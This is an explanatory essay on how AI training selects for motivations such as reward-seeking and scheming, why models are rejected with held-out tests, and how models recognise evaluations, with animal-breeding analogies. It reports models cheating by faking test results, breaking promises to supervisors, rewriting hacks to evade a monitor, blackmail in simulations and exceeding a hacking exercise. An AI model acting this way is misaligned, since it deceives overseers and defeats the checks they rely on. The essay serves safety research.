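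Adding tasks changes the outcome if skill at reasoning about reward carries over between tasks and ordinary tricks do not. Each new task then strengthens reward-seeking but not the tricks used on other tasks. Above some number of tasks (the post's "critical diversity"), reward-seeking outcompetes the tricks. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks this takes, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log scale. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying similarity showed the same pattern.

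These results assume that reward-seeking helps on average from the start and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The post describes some of its other assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that ordinary improvement at the task doesn't help reward-seeking attempts. One commenter pointed out that many general skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer well. Nobody has yet measured the model's main quantities in a language model, so the claim that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely is best treated as a hypothesis.

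### Why the intended motivation loses ground

Developers usually want an AI that follows instructions and does the task properly. If the score were perfect, this motivation would be as fit as any other. But suppose that, in the earlier example of a company choosing among coding agents, ten of the 200 tasks have faulty checks that reject correct code. An agent that wants to write correct code fails all ten, so it scores five percentage points lower than an equally skilled agent that wants to pass and writes whatever the checks accept. The agents' true pass rates had a standard deviation of only two points, so this gap would outweigh all but very large differences in skill.

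Developers can respond by fixing the checks or by changing the instructions to allow the rewarded behaviour. In the second approach, known as inoculation prompting, the developer might tell the AI during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. An AI that exploits them is then still doing what it was told, so training is less likely to weaken its motivation to follow instructions.

Training on a flawed score may also leave the intended motivation mostly in place. The agent could acquire a few unintended drives that take over where good intentions score badly, so that it means well in general but cheats on tests. Or training could change the agent's beliefs instead of its aims, by teaching it that the developers want it to cheat. That agent might stop if someone convinced it that they don't, whereas a reward-seeker would have no reason to stop.

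### Influences that compete with selection

The second half of the behavioral selection model covers how likely each motivation was before selection acted on it. Mallen and Shlegeris call the influences on this likelihood implicit priors, by analogy with Bayesian statistics, where confidence in a conclusion depends on both new evidence and how probable it was beforehand.

Pretraining on human text is probably the strongest influence on current models. Many finish reinforcement learning without some of the hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them and so were never reinforced for them. Their behaviour therefore stays closer to what they learned from text. This may give the developer's intended motivation an early advantage, since that text includes a good deal about how models should behave.

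Simplicity is a reason to expect fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general goal may take up fewer of the network's parameters than many narrow drives. Schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, though, because at every step they have to reason from a distant goal to the need for reward. Reward-seekers don't need that reasoning, and a model acting out of habit is faster still. A schemer might turn into a reward-seeker if training never exercises its distant goal and that goal fades.

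According to the counting argument, a goal picked at random is more likely to make an AI a schemer than a fitness-seeker, because many different long-term goals give an AI a reason to scheme, while few would make it a fitness-seeker. One commenter replied that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This objection seems right, since language models write sentences even though random strings of letters vastly outnumber them.

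No one has quantified these priors, and they point in different directions, so the model does not predict which motivation will win. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect the fittest motivation to necessarily win, because training will not optimise behaviour hard enough to ensure that. Another commenter thought that the first dangerously capable AIs would be so far from optimal that the priors deserve more attention than selection.

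The order of events in training could also matter. An AI that is penalised for a crude hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Its motivations would then depend on its history, and a single causal graph could not predict them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with a simulation in which the strategies the learner happens to try first can determine its final solution.

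Readers of the original post also objected that it leaves out reflection. A capable AI might think about its own aims and revise them, as people do. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that this was an important omission and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen added that cultural evolution explains much of what humans want, and expected something similar among AIs once they can keep memories and communicate over long periods. On this view, the model is most useful for the short to medium term.

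### When developers choose among finished models

AI companies can use a held-out test only to accept or reject models before release, never as a training signal, so the test can penalise motivations that training rewards. A reward-seeker does well in training but fails a test that offers reward for bad behaviour, because it takes the reward. Influence-seekers and schemers have a reason to pass, since they lose their chance at deployment if they fail. Rejecting models on such tests could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave agents that hide their motives better, unless developers can also detect those agents. Schemers may still give themselves away, because it is hard to tell a test from a real opportunity.

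A model's motivations are hard to test when it suspects that any interaction may be a test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to nearly any interaction with long reasoning about what the environment is really for, including guesses about what the testers want it to think they want. Any choice such a model makes can be explained in several ways.

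Developers can also spoil a held-out test by adjusting their training until the results look good. This may teach the model to recognise tests and behave well in them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The argument that competition produces selfish AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader claim about selection, covering whole populations of AI products regardless of how they were trained. Like PBT agents, AI products meet the three conditions for Darwinian evolution. Hendrycks argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Companies and governments under competitive pressure will adopt the most effective agents they can find. An agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law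 has more options than one ordered never to break it, and will sometimes outperform it. Over many generations, Hendrycks expected deceptive and power-seeking agents to outcompete the others.

The main published objection comes from the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions but point out that dog breeding also meets them and has produced many meek, obedient animals. What selection produces depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. At present, people decide which AI systems to copy and release, so domestication is the better comparison. Competition need not erode safety either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. Boudry and Friederich also answer the worry that AI systems are too opaque to control by noting that breeders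 shaped animals for centuries without knowing about DNA.

Boudry and Friederich don't equate domestication with safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that Darwinian selection deserves more attention in debates about AI risk, since it is known to produce selfish creatures and works on computers as well as in nature.

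The domestication argument refutes the claim that competition by itself must produce selfish AI, but it is weaker where the selector can't see the trait. An owner knows when a dog bites, and passengers hear about crashes, but a developer may not find out that an agent cheated. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides selfish motives to get through selection must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. One possible explanation, from the behavioral selection model, is that training could produce some long-term goal by accident, without a gradual build-up over generations. Almost any such goal would give the agent a reason to hide it. Boudry and Friederich allow that this could happen but say that it would not be natural selection, so the disagreement here is largely about what counts as natural selection.

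### Measuring whether models follow the grader

An AI motivated by reward and an AI motivated to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

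The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. In early trials, they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred everyone else's from them. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the grader-pleasing model's use of one style by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model was an exception and still leaned slightly towards the grader.

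They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader grew during the run. The results changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either against European law, which suggests that later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

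Another experiment used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty. It did so 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks finished. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. If selection had rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked quite honest, and the selection results would not have shown that its honesty depended on the reward.

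This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, although it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method does not distinguish a schemer from an AI that wants reward for its own sake, since both follow the grader. It also took a lot of tuning, so if it detects no reward-seeking in a new model, the cause might be the documents.

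Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, which the team takes as a sign that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

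### Reward hackers without broader misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov give a narrower interpretation in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train the same two base models on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring, without telling the models that exploits existed. Both models learned to cheat reliably. They had designed some tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

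The cheating carried over only partly to new tasks. The trained models cheated more at chess against a strong program, and on a task about speeding up calculations one of them found tricks that the researchers had not expected. On other tasks, the models tried one idea and gave up. In a maze task, a model could have exploited the file that defined the reward. It rarely looked for the file, but succeeded when it did. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, which is closer to a mixture of narrow drives than to a general pursuit of reward.

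*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found almost no misconduct beyond reward hacking. Scores were close to zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. The researchers also tried to provoke worse behaviour by telling the models in a prompt that reward hacking was unsafe and unacceptable, while continuing to reward it. Reward hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the prompt. A commenter on the paper quotes an OpenAI analysis that likewise found no case of another model adopting a malicious persona when it misbehaved.

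The two studies' results conflict less than their interpretations do. Højmark and colleagues measured the jump from 33 to 86 points on short programming tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov saw their largest increases in reward-seeking on tasks that resembled the training or had obvious scoring. Both results fit a reward-seeking motivation that operates mainly in coding. Yudelson and Ivanov add that their training may have been too short or too poorly tuned to produce a more general motivation.

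Other experiments have found that reward hacking leads to wider misconduct. Anthropic researchers saw strong effects, including sabotage, in models that had first read documents about the hacks. In *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, Yudelson and Ivanov repeated that work with open models and found some misalignment, but they describe the effect as inconsistent, with rates of about 4 to 12 per cent in the strongest cases. The effect may arise because the documents teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which it may associate with a malicious character. But Anthropic also saw the effect when it described the hacks only in the prompt, so the documents can't be the whole explanation. The base models aren't resistant to misalignment either, since both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on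 examples of insecure code.

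## What changes when a separate test is used to reject models

A developer who suspects that training has produced a reward hacker, or something worse, can write a test for it. The developer can then penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test, or keep the test out of training and use it only to reject finished models that fail. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that training against a detector of misalignment (aims that differ from what the developers intended) is doomed, but that rejecting finished models with the same detector is a good idea, even though the surviving models pass in both cases.

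### The arithmetic of rejection

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model. The developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, about 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. Half of the 180 passing models would be aligned, so a developer who trains one model at a time, each from a random idea, and stops at the first pass has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with an aligned model. Only 18 per cent of models pass, so this takes about 5.6 training runs on average.

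The general rule is Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

The odds start at 1 to 9 and the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes them even.

The result is different if the developer trains against the test instead. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has a neighbour with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes. Since gradient descent moves in small steps, it will probably find that neighbour. Almost every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. This is a guess about how training behaves, as MacDermott acknowledges, whereas the 50 per cent figure follows from the assumptions.

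MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test for French by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice asks strangers in the street, and the first to translate it correctly does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the winner is someone who looked up the answer.

A second test can help a lot if it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. It then passes 81 of the 90 remaining aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. This raises the chance that a passing model is aligned to 90 per cent, and the number of training runs per success to about 11. But a second test that makes the same mistakes as the first passes the same 180 models.

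MacDermott accepts that the starting numbers may also be much worse than in this case. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, rejecting the models that fail raises the chance of alignment to about 2 per cent.

One commenter objected that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that 20 per cent of ideas work in the easy case and none in the hard one. On average, 10 per cent of ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But if the first five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance is only about 34 per cent, because the failures make it more likely that no idea works. The reply was that some ideas would probably fail even if alignment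 were easy, so testing would still be useful. That seems right, but a developer should trust a pass less after a long series of failures.

### Which misaligned models get through

Among misaligned models, selection with a test favours those that recognise it. Suppose 60 of the 900 misaligned models recognise the test and behave well during it, while 30 of the other 840 pass by luck. The test catches 90 per cent of misaligned models, but the share of them that recognise it rises from 7 per cent before selection to 67 per cent afterwards. A second test of a similar style would remove almost all the lucky ones and none of the recognisers. A model that passed both would therefore have a 57 per cent chance of being aligned, rather than the 90 per cent expected if the tests' errors were independent. If 240 of the 900 could recognise the test, a model that passed the original test would have only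 a 25 per cent chance of being aligned.

Selecting models with a test can spread a hidden ability to recognize the test. Scheming models would have a reason to use this ability, but it doesn't require a plan, since even simple digital organisms have evolved to behave differently when tested.

### Reusing the test

Real developers use earlier models' scores to decide what to change next, rather than choosing at random, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott accepts that this makes rejection more like training, but points out that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to a validation set is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

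The size of the reduction depends on how the developer searches. Suppose the developer slightly adjusts the same idea after each failure and tests again. The adjustments don't affect the model's aims, but each version gets a fresh test result with the same 90 per cent accuracy.

| Versions allowed per idea | Misaligned ideas that eventually pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
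| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 10% |

With ten versions per idea, the developer has lost most of the benefit of rejection without ever training on the test.

Anthropic reported a similar test in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company uses an automated monitor to detect reward hacking during training. Researchers took records of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt per record, no hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent did. Anthropic does not train against this monitor and considers the 50-attempt condition unrealistically harsh, but the monitor was still much less reliable against a search that could see its results.

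According to the same report, Anthropic tries to fix problems without making its tests less reliable. It uses monitoring and audits to find problems, but doesn't tune its fixes against the results. When an audit finds a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces it and try out fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a different source and doesn't resemble the test. For example, Anthropic spent several months on a fix for models that resorted to blackmail in simulated office scenarios, using data very unlike those scenarios. It rates the risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment tests as low.

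This separation should slow the loss of information but can't stop it entirely, because what the audits find still influences how Anthropic trains its models. A technical error also exposed the model's private reasoning to the scoring code in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic thinks this may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

### When training on the test is better

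A developer who keeps a test in reserve gives up whatever good it could have done in training. A published response to MacDermott uses the odds formula to show this. Training against a test changes both parts of the formula. It usually makes a pass less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. In MacDermott's case, using the test only to reject models gives a 50 per cent chance that a model that passes is aligned. If training on the test made it useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would be better off training on it.

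The response suggests that this is most plausible early in training, when a weak model may not be able to fake honesty. Rewarding honest answers at that stage could make the model more honest, and the habit might last as it grows more capable. The same reward might only teach a capable model with settled aims to fake honesty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that training against stand-ins for good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. According to Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the value of training against a detector depends on how robust the detector is.

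A developer who can afford only one large training run can't reject failed models and train again. The response to MacDermott recommends using the best tests on cheaper trial runs to learn which training ideas work before starting the large one.

The rate of detected misbehaviour falls whether the misbehaviour stops or the detector stops catching it, so a lower rate doesn't show which has happened. One proposed experiment would train against one of several detection methods and measure how much worse the others become at finding the misbehaviour that remains. The result would show how far the methods share blind spots, and therefore how useful a second test would be.

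### How often language models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted from prompted awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions on its own that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

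Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes two outside organisations' test results for the model, which was released in September 2025. The Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1, but that it did about as well as earlier models when asked to tell tests from real use. Apollo Research found clear references to testing in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never engaged in strategic deception in Apollo's tests, while comparison models did so up to 12 per cent of the time. In at least some cases, though, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, so Apollo could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the good result.

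Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests grew during training, both in what the model wrote and in its internal activity. Anthropic suspects the cause was safety training on situations broadly similar to those in the tests. If so, the trait came mainly from that training rather than from the rejection of finished models, and the change belongs to the training term of the Price equation.

Reusing the same scenarios made the problem worse for the next model. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suite consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios, and the model often remarked that they looked like tests, so Anthropic no longer trusted the suite to predict behaviour in real situations of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined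 to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that either a pass or a fail would have meant little.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than its predecessors, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 the same month reported that awareness of being tested does not always appear in the model's written reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

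This rise fits the idea that repeated testing favours models that recognise tests, but other causes would also produce it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that awareness appears to increase with model size, so developers might see the rise even if they never rejected a model. Changes in style can also inflate the count. According to hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more comments about testing than Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused more requests and worded its refusals differently. Testing the idea directly would require comparing accepted checkpoints with rejected ones to see whether the accepted ones recognise tests more often.

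### Whether recognition changes the results

A model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

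Experiments on models' internals have found that recognising a test has a moderate effect on behaviour. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with fiction, fakery and testing, which made the model treat scenarios as more real. Misbehaviour increased in some tests, mainly because the model followed harmful instructions more readily. But even under the most damaging version of the intervention, it misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of its improvement over those models. The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and they suspect that noticing a test simply reminds it of its ethical principles.

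The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports a similar result, with modest increases in misuse and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic adds that asking "is this a test?" could be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the question would also help with real users.

The newest models may react more strongly to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. In November 2026, the blogger peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

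Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, and peralice tentatively thinks the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. A developer who used the honeypots to choose between them would strongly favour Fable 5.2, though its advantage may exist mostly in honeypots. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and picked the task with the most telling change. The added sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well.

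Anthropic's own measurement for the related Claude Mythos 5.2 supports this. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card includes almost no information on how those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can work out how far to discount a pass.

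Developers sometimes set aside transcripts in which a model mentions a test. In a 2026 audit, Anthropic drew its main cases from transcripts without such remarks, but acknowledged that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested. Evidence from outside the tests is more likely to have different blind spots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the alignment assessment as only one of four arguments against severe hidden misalignment. The others concern experience with earlier models and how the company trains its models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use as well as running fixed tests.

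Such monitoring can find behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour from early versions of Mythos Preview when its own staff used the model in complex settings, not when it ran its test suite. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 after the model's alignment assessment. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards were switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

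## Breeding experiments in which selecting one trait changed others

Animal breeders often keep an unselected control line beside the line they are selecting, or breed two lines in opposite directions. Comparing the lines reveals changes in traits that nobody selected. These changes can have several causes. One gene may affect both the selected trait and another (pleiotropy), or genes for the two traits may sit close together on a chromosome and be inherited together (linkage). *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) adds competition between traits for limited food and energy to these standard explanations. Chance can also change traits in a small line, and sometimes the breeder's measure captured something other than the intended trait.

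### Poultry bred for temperament

Suppose a breeder selects hens using an index, a weighted total of several traits, that rewards egg number and penalises excitability. Excitability could still rise if its genetic link to egg number were strong enough. The breeder could try to set a penalty large enough to prevent this, but Rauw and colleagues warn that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and can differ between populations. A developer who subtracts a few points for sycophancy from a model's score therefore can't assume that sycophancy will decline.

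American researchers bred one line of Japanese quail for a low response of corticosterone, a stress hormone, to brief restraint, and another for a high response. The high line's response became at least double the low line's. According to Jones and Hocking (1999), in *Genetic Selection for Poultry Behaviour*, the low-response quail were also less afraid of unfamiliar objects and approaching people, and had smaller hormonal responses to cold, crating, social disturbance and lack of food and water. They were also bigger than the high-response birds, and a series of stressors did less harm to their growth and bones. These side effects are welcome, but comparing two selected lines can't show how much of the difference came from each.

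The selection changed much more than the response to restraint, but researchers had to test the birds under other kinds of stress to find this out.

Shared genes plausibly explain the quail results, because separate breeding programmes produced similar patterns. French researchers selected quail for long or short tonic immobility, the time a bird stays frozen after someone briefly holds it down. After twenty generations, the lines differed 25-fold, and the short-immobility birds were calmer in many other situations. Selecting quail or chickens for high body weight also reduced fear. Jones and Hocking suggest that all these programmes may have changed the same underlying trait, perhaps fearfulness. But Rauw and colleagues describe turkeys selected for weight that stayed frozen longer than an unselected control line, so selecting for weight doesn't make all poultry calmer.

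In one study of the French lines, restraint unexpectedly caused a larger hormonal response in the short-immobility quail, the supposedly calm line. Jones and Hocking could explain this only by genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that affects small populations most.

Researchers bred quail that dustbathed little, and the birds also became more fearful. The test was probably a poor measure of dustbathing, because the quail had never encountered the bathing material before and nervous birds may have avoided it because it was new. Jones and Hocking think the researchers had actually selected for fear of novelty, which would mean the result doesn't show a genetic link between dustbathing and fear.

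The French researchers guarded against this kind of mistake when they bred quail for sociability. They put week-old chicks on a treadmill and measured how far each ran to stay near other chicks. Because fear might affect the result, they also measured tonic immobility, a fear response, and selected chicks by how far their sociability scores differed from what their immobility predicted. After 26 generations, the average score was 1,092 in the high line, 134 in unselected controls and −27 in the low line.

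Even with this correction, the selection affected more than the chicks' wish for company. High-line adults mated more efficiently than low-line adults, although the researchers had tested the birds as chicks, before they had begun to mate. High-line birds also stayed agitated for at least three days when isolated, and kept close to companions even when this made it harder to eat and drink. A developer could correct a score in the same way, for instance by comparing answers with others of similar length, but this removes only the influences the developer has thought to measure.

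### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known claim that selecting for one trait changed others comes from a fox-breeding experiment in Siberia. In the late 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully to a hand in the cage. After about ten generations, he had foxes that sought human attention. Some had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, and the breeding season had lengthened. These traits resemble the "domestication syndrome", a set of features supposedly shared by many domestic animals. Belyaev proposed that selection on behaviour had altered the regulation of several bodily systems at once. Later researchers suggested a more specific cause, involving the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that gives rise to tissues involved in nearly all these traits.

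Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) challenged this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* by tracing the foxes' ancestry. Belyaev's 1979 paper called the unselected foxes "wild controls", but they descended from foxes from Prince Edward Island, Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. The farmers had deliberately selected for white markings. Their foxes were unusually friendly, and photographs and records from the farms show floppy ears and suggest a long breeding season, so most of the syndrome existed before Belyaev began his experiment.

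Lord and colleagues set three conditions for calling a trait a side effect of selecting for tameness. The trait must appear or quickly become more common when selection starts, be more common in selected animals than in unselected ones, and be more common in the tamer animals within the selected population. None of the fox traits met all three conditions. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, curled tails in 9 and 1 per cent, and ears that stayed floppy past three weeks in 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. The original reports did not indicate whether these differences were statistically significant, and Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamest foxes had the most patches or the curliest tails.

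Drift could account for even the larger differences, because the foxes had passed through at least three small founding groups, in Canada, in Russia and in the experiment. The experimenters' expectations may have contributed too, since they were looking for the syndrome and could see each fox's coat as they judged its behaviour. The longer breeding season is easier to explain as a direct result of tameness, because chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment noted that if a fox became more fearful with age, it stopped breeding early in the season.

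Two replies appeared in 2020. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the three conditions are too strict and exclude features that are nearly universal in domestic animals. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also objected to the evaluation. This dispute is mainly about whether a syndrome exists across species. The criticism of the fox experiment is harder to answer, because nobody can show that selection for tameness caused a trait that the foxes already had and that other breeders had selected for.

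The same three conditions would be useful for AI agents. If every version of an agent that survives selection flatters its users, the developer should check whether the base model already did so, whether agents trained without selection do it less, and whether the highest-scoring survivors do it most. The base model check is easy to forget, but Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one of the misconduct tests described earlier before any training in reward hacking.

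### Fast growth and high milk yield

Livestock breeders have selected for production in far more animals than the quail and fox experiments used. Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 reports of harmful side effects from this selection. The table lists some of the clearest comparisons.

| Selected for | Side effect | Selected animals | Comparison animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in turkeys | Deaths after infection with *Pasteurella* bacteria | 72.1% | 43.6% (unselected line) |
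| Weight in chickens | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% (line selected for low weight) |
| Commercial meat chickens, 1991 | Abnormal cartilage in the leg | 47.5% | 1.2% (unselected line from 1957) |
| Milk yield in Holstein cows | Days from calving to next pregnancy | 217 | 74 (unselected cows) |
| Milk yield in Jersey cows | Days from calving to next pregnancy | 110 | 99 (unselected cows) |

The 1991 and 1957 chickens came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole gap in leg problems. The Holstein result comes from only 20 cows at the end of a 20-year experiment, while the Jersey experiment was much larger and found a gap of only 11 days. Another Holstein experiment found no significant difference between the selected and control groups in how this interval changed over the years.

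Among the 20 Holsteins, the selected cows ovulated about as soon after calving as the others, at 31 and 29 days, but took 66 days instead of 43 to show signs of heat. Farmers use those signs to decide when to inseminate, so the selected cows may have taken longer to become pregnant partly because a change in their behaviour made it harder to tell when they were fertile.

Growth experiments on small animals gave more consistent results. In *An investigation into the consequences of selection for growth, size and efficiency*, Scholtz, Roux and Schoeman surveyed 60 selection experiments on rodents and poultry. Almost 90 per cent of the experiments that selected for body mass or growth rate led to more body fat, lower fertility or survival, or both, compared with only 15 per cent of those that selected for feed efficiency. The efficiency experiments were shorter on average, but among experiments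 that lasted 10 to 15 generations, the figures were still about 90 per cent and 25 per cent. The 25 per cent represents only one experiment out of four.

Appetite explains much of the extra fat. In *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, Roberts suggests that mice selected for fast early growth need to eat a lot, and that their food intake doesn't fall enough when the growth of lean tissue slows. Experiments on chickens also suggest that selection for weight changes appetite. On their first day of life, chicks from a low-weight line could be force-fed 150 per cent more food than they ate freely, while chicks from a high-weight line were already eating as much as they could hold.

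Changing the test conditions can remove this side effect. Scholtz and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers selected mice for growth under two feeding regimes. Mice that could eat freely became fatter and hungrier over the generations. When the researchers limited food to 82 per cent of that amount, selection for growth reduced both appetite and fatness. Feed efficiency improved under both regimes. AI developers could try something similar by giving every agent the same limited number of tokens per task, so that an agent could no longer raise its score simply by writing more.

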